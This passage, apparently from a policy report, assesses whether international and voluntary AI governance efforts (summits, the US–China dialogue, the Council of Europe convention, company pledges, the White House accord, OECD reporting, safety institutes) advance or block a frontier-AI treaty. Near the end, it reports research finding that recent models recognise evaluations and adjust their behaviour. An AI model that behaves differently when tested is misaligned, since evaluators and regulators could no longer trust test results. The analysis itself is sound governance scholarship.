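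The score for organisational features does not measure an institution's power. The forest forum had a founding resolution, a secretariat, voting rules and a membership of every UN state, so it would have scored at least 4. WAICO's score is already out of date because the organisation now has a founding agreement and members, but it could have both without being able to make policy.

China has not clearly opposed a treaty on frontier AI, so the best sign of a decoy is missing. Guey and colleagues offer a more convincing motive, which scholars call competitive regime creation, in which a state that dislikes the rules of existing institutions builds a new one to contest them. Western-led groups tend to admit countries that share their values and to focus on rights and safety. WAICO gives China a way to lead countries that feel excluded. WAICO could still make a global treaty harder to reach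 by leaving two groups with rival standards, as Drezner's theory would predict, but that would be a side effect of competition.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The dialogue between the United States and China grew out of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first session in September 2026, during the eighth round of talks on tariffs and other economic matters. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the session, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced that the dialogue would continue.

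The United States and China described their AI dialogue in slightly different terms. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China described it as an AI dialogue to "exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Both governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Before a trip to China in November, Bessent said he wanted to share good methods for testing advanced models and to keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

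President Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that use AI. In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should start without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The narrower version covers far fewer decisions, because an army makes thousands of small decisions for every major operation.

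The Chinese account was vaguer. According to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that their countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the two governments left the military understanding out of their written statements. In November 2024, by contrast, President Biden and Xi had affirmed in writing that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more, but neither government could easily hold the other to it.

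The two governments' publicly known results by late November were an agreement to create an incident channel, an unwritten understanding, and a date for their next session, 27 November. The channel is the most useful of these. Like the voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents, it could prepare the way for a binding duty if officials use it and record what they learn about which incidents are worth reporting.

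The dialogue's origin in trade talks could limit it. The officials in charge also negotiate over tariffs. Bessent considers American leadership in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Either government might stop the AI talks to gain an advantage in another dispute.

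### An open refusal does not need a decoy

| | Summits | UN panel and Dialogue | WAICO | US–China dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for a treaty when governments created it | Weak among governments | Mostly from scientists and campaigners | Rising | Strong |
| A known treaty opponent founded it | No clear evidence | No, the United States opposed the panel | No clear evidence | Yes, the United States |
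| Founders cite it against stronger proposals | No clear example | No clear example | No clear example | No clear example |
| Signs of a first step | A regular scientific report, but a missed deadline on thresholds | A yearly report and a review | A standing organisation | An incident channel |

Dimitrov's blocking hypothesis applies to governments that fear criticism for refusing a treaty outright. The Trump administration does not seem to fear such criticism. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. Neither man claimed that an existing forum made a treaty unnecessary.

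This makes a treaty less likely, but it is also evidence against the decoy theory. A treaty opponent among the founders is normally one of the better signs that an institution is a decoy. That sign should count for less with the US–China dialogue, because the United States has avoided a treaty without using an excuse.

The Trump administration may want a decoy later. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*. Trump had already brought AI executives together in September to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation. If American officials start citing that agreement or the dialogue with China when they reject Singapore's convention, the evidence for a decoy will be much stronger.

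It is also hard to argue that the forums have prevented a treaty so far. Official demand for binding rules rose after three years of summits, though a successful decoy should have reduced it. Demand might have risen sooner without the summits, but nobody can test that. The United States, where developers build many of the most capable models, would probably have refused a treaty anyway.

### Is it too early for a treaty?

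Leicht thinks treaties will nearly always fail if they are written before governments feel the harm of having none. His example is the naval arms race after the First World War, which good arguments did not stop. Britain and the United States signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922 because Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had less need for warships.

He argues that the United States needs little from other countries on AI, since it could regulate most frontier developers through its own laws. A treaty would also need verification, which might expose secret details of how companies train their models. Governments guard those details more closely as they realise their military value. Middle-sized countries have little to offer in exchange, and the two leading powers may suspect them of wanting a treaty to catch up.

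Leicht also objects that governments keep changing their minds about what AI is. The EU began its AI Act as a technical law on product safety. When AI became a major political issue, senior politicians reopened compromises that their officials had already settled, and the act almost failed. A treaty would take years to negotiate and would probably run into several such changes. Leicht therefore recommends preparing short, narrow agreements that leaders could adopt in a crisis. His rough model is the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, though he admits it did not last.

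Chesterman also believes that major changes in global institutions require a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the UN followed the Second. But these examples leave out the many crises that produced no institutions. Chesterman himself mentions the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as an example of swift action.

Recent events partly support Leicht. Washington and Beijing have chosen a few narrow subjects, such as incidents and military decisions, and avoided anything like a general treaty. But he also doubted that further warnings would change governments' minds, and said middle powers were poorly informed and lacked leverage. In September 2026, 21 governments asked for mandatory tests. They may have more leverage than he allows, because they control access to their markets. At Bridgetown, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that 18 heads of state and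 government and 11 AI leaders had signed a Paris Call for AI Security, and he wanted companies to accept its principles as a condition for selling in those markets. If a large market such as the EU imposed that condition, developers would have a strong reason to comply even without an American signature.

If Leicht is right, today's forums are not preventing a treaty, because none is yet possible. They would still be wasting time if they produced nothing negotiators could use in a crisis. The thresholds promised at Seoul would have been the kind of text he wants governments to have ready. Waiting for a crisis is also riskier for some dangers than for others, because governments could write rules after a serious cyberattack but perhaps not after losing control of a very capable system.

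### A binding treaty with wide exceptions

In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It opened for signature that September, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. All three had signed the Bletchley Declaration ten months earlier, so taking part in voluntary summits evidently did not stop them from signing a binding treaty.

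The convention requires its parties to ensure that AI systems respect human rights and do not undermine democratic institutions. They must assess risks, provide remedies for people whose rights a system has violated, and consider whether to ban some uses. These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each government can either apply the convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures" that serve the same purpose. Most frontier developers are private companies, so the convention's effect on them depends largely on which option their governments choose.

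The convention's exceptions are broad. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international law. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. These exceptions cover much of what worries people who want a frontier AI treaty, such as a developer privately training a dangerous model.

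Csernatoni welcomed the convention as a possible model for other regions but thought it could amount to minimum standards with few obligations. She also criticised its vague wording and its lack of strong compliance reporting and enforcement. It does require governments to report within two years of joining, and regularly after that, on what they have done. Its members will also meet in a conference that can consider amendments, so the obligations could grow.

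A year after the convention opened for signature, nobody had ratified it. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Those three will probably have to come from countries such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland or Ukraine, because EU countries are joining through the EU, which is not a member of the Council. Csernatoni had warned that the 2024 American election might change some signatories' direction, and the United States now looks very unlikely to ratify.

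The convention is good evidence against the strongest version of the decoy theory, that voluntary forums stop governments from making binding rules on the same technology. Its negotiators based their definition of AI on the OECD's, whose voluntary AI principles date from 2019, so soft law helped them write a treaty. The convention is weaker evidence about frontier AI. The governments that signed in 2024 accepted duties that many of them already had under human rights law, and they excluded defence, national security and most research, all of which binding rules on the most capable models would affect.

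## Company codes, reporting schemes and the network of AI institutes

The Council of Europe's convention is least strict about private companies, and almost all of AI developers' international commitments are voluntary. Since 2023, developers have accepted several codes at the request of governments, and some have filed reports with the OECD. A group of governments has also set up institutes to test the developers' models. EU and American state laws have since made some of the promised practices mandatory, but no treaty has.

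### What the companies promised

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined the following year. The companies promised to red-team their models before release (attack them to find dangerous behaviour), share information about risks, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who found flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, report what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer.

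That October, the G7 countries published a code of conduct through the Hiroshima Process, which Japan had started during its G7 presidency. The code's 11 actions cover many of the same topics as the White House commitments. Companies had signed those commitments, but they did not sign the code.

The pledges that 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were more demanding. Each company promised to publish a safety framework setting thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below them. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them.

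No outside body had the job of checking any of these promises. The White House did not even ask the companies to report back.

### An average score of 53 percent

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether 16 companies had kept the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the commitments' wording, and searched for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers each scored all 480 company-indicator pairs independently. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team discussed the rest.

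The companies met 53 percent of the indicators on average, and none had a perfect score. OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80, Google 77 and Apple 13.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Other points were too easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, often because they made no models that produce either. All 16 got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they all belonged to the same government consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared information with the government.

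Companies scored worst on the security of model weights. The study's abstract gives an average of 17 percent for this commitment, while its results section gives 22.9 percent. Eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7 percent, so the average could not have been higher than 20.8 percent and the lower figure must be the right one.

Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments had changed a company's behavior, because a company can easily keep a promise to do what it was going to do anyway. Downs and colleagues made the same point about treaties. Every company in the study reported its models' capabilities, which it needs to do to sell them. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its business practices already fitted the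 commitments better.

### A promise that its author withdrew

At least twelve companies had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025, so the Seoul pledges were not entirely the "empty promises that did not see the light of day" that Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk* called them. But the frameworks are not very good. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored them between 8 and 35 percent on 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The study assessed what the companies had written, not whether they followed it. No audit from 2026 appears to have tested whether all the Seoul signatories kept their pledges.

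Anthropic's framework shows how easily a company can withdraw a promise. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a dangerous model. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

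Anthropic's revised policy no longer promises a pause in a close race, when such a promise matters most. The change is understandable, because if one company stops while its rivals continue, the dangerous models will probably arrive anyway, perhaps from a less careful developer.

The company did not need anyone's agreement to make the change. States can leave treaties too, as Finland and its neighbours decided to do with the landmine ban, but they normally have to give notice, which gives other members time to respond. The episode also gives companies a reason to favour binding rules, because a company loses much less by pausing when its competitors have to pause too.

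### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent committee of the board should receive both sets of findings. The accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method.

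The accord has no legal force, and its wording is weak even for a voluntary text. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares it with the agreements that American officials negotiate when a foreign investment threatens national security, which must be verifiable and enforceable. The accord's signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls, and the word "will" appears only where they promise to meet regularly and set standards. The article also describes the accord as less detailed than the 2023 commitments.

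The extract of the accord in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) includes a closing sentence in which the companies say they are "committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. This public promise carries some legal risk, because American regulators can sometimes act against a company that deceives consumers about its practices. But it would be hard to prove in court that a company's controls were not "robust".

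After meeting the signatories on 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, which is more than the White House arranged in 2023, but they may not learn what the auditor finds.

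The administration already had another voluntary scheme. An executive order of 2 June asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The framework for reviewing the models was confidential, and in September advocates asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the scheme gives the government any real power.

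### Did the accord hold up legislation?

The suspicion that the accord is a decoy rests mainly on events in Washington on the day it was signed. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that after lunch at the White House, House Speaker Mike Johnson resisted calls for regulation, did not commit to any legislation, and instead praised the industry's "statement of principles". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that the accord should give people more confidence in the technology, which is the effect a decoy is supposed to have.

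That day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a binding alternative, a bill creating an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards. The bill would have required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and to report the most urgent safety incidents within 72 hours. Warner used a procedure that, much like a consensus rule, lets any senator block passage by objecting, and Ted Cruz objected.

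But Cruz did not cite the accord. He thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, wanted a role for independent judges, and insisted that federal standards also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He told the Senate that he was still working on his own bill.

The opposition was also older than the accord. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Johnson warned on 13 September against rushing AI legislation, and that the next day Trump dismissed industry leaders' calls for a slowdown. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported on the morning of the signing that the talks had already stalled. The accord gave Johnson something positive to talk about, but he would probably have refused to promise a law even without the accord.

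Its text even allows for legislation, since the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This clause commits them to very little because it has no date or trigger. The 2023 commitments were clearer on this, because the companies intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force.

The accord also failed to quiet the public. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections five weeks later, and 56 percent of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That figure exaggerates demand for rules on frontier AI, because data centres raise concerns about electricity prices as well as safety. By December, Senator Elizabeth Warren was citing the conduct of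 Nvidia's chief executive, one of the accord's signatories, as proof that Congress must pass laws, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

The new Congress will provide a better test. If the companies or the administration respond to bills in 2027 by pointing to the auditors they have hired, they will be using the accord as an excuse, whatever they intended when they signed it.

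### Reports to the OECD

Unlike the other codes, the G7's Hiroshima code has a standard reporting form. The OECD launched the reporting scheme in February 2025 and hosts it. Participating companies answer questions on how they identify and test for risks, secure their systems, inform users, govern themselves and handle incidents. They also report how they label AI-generated content, what safety research they fund, and what they do to make AI benefit society. Anyone can read the answers online.

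About twenty organisations filed reports in the first round in 2025, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and several Japanese companies. Some others were small organisations that do not develop frontier models, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how much frontier development the scheme covers. Meta was not among the companies that promised to take part when the scheme launched.

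A company reporting to the OECD decides what to disclose and writes its own answers. The OECD does not inspect the company to check them, and it has no penalty for a false answer or for not filing. It published an analysis of the first reports in September 2025. No government appears to have acted against a company because of what it reported or failed to report.

Companies report to the OECD scheme in roughly the way countries report to the UN's forest forum, and the scheme has similar weaknesses. A company with poor practices can stay out. The common form does make it easier to compare companies and to notice when one changes its answer. Wang and colleagues, who had to search hundreds of documents for this kind of information, recommended that companies report what they had done about each commitment and that outsiders be able to verify it. The OECD scheme meets the first half of that recommendation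 for the companies that choose to take part.

### The network of institutes

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They wanted to cooperate on research, develop common ways of testing models and interpreting the results, and help countries with less expertise take part.

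In December 2025 the members of the network of AI institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. By then Britain had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names partly reflect a political turn away from safety, especially in Washington. They may also have helped keep the United States in the network.

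The network seems to have no budget or permanent staff of its own, so it depends on what its members can spare. Their resources are very unequal. Britain began with £100 million for the team that became its institute, while some other members have only a small group inside an existing agency.

The institutes have carried out several joint exercises in which teams in different countries run the same tests on the same models. The first, in 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, so the institutes did not need the company's permission. Later exercises covered performance in different languages and the behaviour of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The main purpose was to improve the tests, because two laboratories that get different results from the same model cannot tell a government whether the model is dangerous.

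A treaty would need this skill. If governments agreed to ban the release of any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, they would also have to agree on a test, a failing score, and who may run the test. Shared tests might help them settle the risk thresholds left open since Seoul, much as experience with the voluntary chemicals procedure helped the negotiators of the chemicals treaty.

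The objection is that the institutes depend on the goodwill of the companies they test. By the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the American institute examine their models directly. A company can refuse access, delay it, or provide a version that differs from the one it later sells. An institute that wants future access also has a reason to be tactful about the company in public. Warner's bill would have replaced this goodwill with a legal right to see a model 45 days before release, but for the new board rather than the institutes.

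Access might not be enough either. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates six ways of governing AI, including the British institute and the companies' own commitments. He points out that recent models can recognise when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and argues that even full access to weights and training records does not solve this. Rost made all the ratings himself and offers his conclusions as hypotheses, but the problem he describes would affect any treaty that relied on testing. It is also a reason to start developing better tests now, and the institutes are among the few public bodies able to do so.

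On balance, the institutes' lack of power is a good reason not to treat them as regulators, but it is weak evidence that they obstruct a treaty.

### From voluntary practice to domestic law

People who see voluntary codes as a first step can point to several practices that later became compulsory.

| Practice | Voluntary version | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for severe risks, including by attacking them | White House, 2023 | EU, since August 2025 |
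| Protect model weights | White House, 2023 | EU, as part of a wider duty on cybersecurity |
| Report serious incidents | G7 code, 2023 | EU; California, usually within 15 days; New York, within 72 hours |
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul, 2024 | California, since January 2026; New York, from January 2027 |
| Hire an outside auditor | White House accord, 2026 | Not in California or New York; proposed in Congress |

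The EU duties in the table apply to general-purpose models that pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk, which the Act presumes from the amount of computing power used in training. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, published in July 2025, that resembles the safety frameworks they had already written. Meta refused to sign the code but must still obey the Act.

California's law is the clearest case of a voluntary promise becoming a legal duty. The governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, but on 29 September 2025 he signed one that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Several of them had already promised to do this in Seoul. Complying was a fairly small burden for those that already had frameworks, and Anthropic supported the bill.

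The companies' codes did not stop the EU's AI Act or California's law, and they supplied some of the laws' content. The timing does not prove that the codes caused the laws, however. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any of the codes existed, and California's legislators might have passed a stronger law if the companies had promised nothing.

These laws have limits too. California lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a company there could still drop a promise to pause. But it could pay a penalty if it broke the promise before changing the framework.

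The same thing need not happen with a treaty, for several reasons. A legislature can pass a law by majority over a company's objections, while a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Most of the leading American developers are in California, but a treaty would have to cover companies in rival countries, whose governments would want proof that the others were complying. The American laws mostly require developers to publish and report, and a treaty that limited what they may build would go much further than anything they have agreed to so far, even voluntarily.

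Domestic laws could create support for a treaty. American AI companies that have to obey strict rules at home could want the same rules for foreign competitors, as European chemical exporters had reason to. But if the United States and the EU already regulate most frontier developers, their governments may see less need for a treaty.

Congress may override the American state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would also bar states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), although one of its sponsors proposed in November to let more protective state laws stand. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026)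 describes a draft by Senate negotiators that combines a duty of care for AI companies with a similar override of state laws.

Such a clause can block stronger rules far more reliably than a voluntary code, because courts enforce it. The White House has also opposed state rules directly. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate leader that a bill requiring public safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate.

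### Applying the signs

| Sign | Company codes | OECD reporting | Institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for binding rules at the start | Some in 2023, strong by the 2026 accord | Some, mostly for national laws | Some, mostly for national laws |
| Opponents of binding rules proposed it | Not clearly in 2023 or 2024; yes in 2026 | No clear evidence | No |
| Negotiators deleted powers | Access before release fell from 90 days to a month in the June 2026 order | No known case | No known case |
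| Someone cites it to block stronger rules | Johnson came close | No clear example | No clear example |
| Duties or powers grow | Some promises became law, but Anthropic withdrew one | Not so far | Better tests, but no right of access |
| Spending on measurement | Left to each company | Little | Yes, this is their main work |

The 2023 commitments look like a first step toward regulation, since their text anticipated it and parts of them became law. The 2026 accord is more suspicious, because a president who opposes regulation signed it with the companies that regulation would bind, while Congress had several binding bills before it. This closely resembles a treaty opponent founding a forum, although the threat here was domestic legislation. However, Trump and Johnson had openly refused legislation before they had an accord to cite, which counts against calling it a decoy.

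The OECD reporting scheme would be a weak excuse for refusing a treaty, because few voters have heard of it and it requires so little of companies. It could remain harmless but not very useful for years. It would be a better sign if a government required companies to file reports in order to sell to the state, or if an auditor checked their answers.

The institutes look most like a first step toward binding rules, because they spend money on measurement and supporters of such rules can use them. The 21 governments that called for mandatory testing in September 2026 would need someone to run the tests, and the institutes are the obvious candidates. But where no law gives the institutes a right to examine a model before its release, a company can end the arrangement by refusing the next request.
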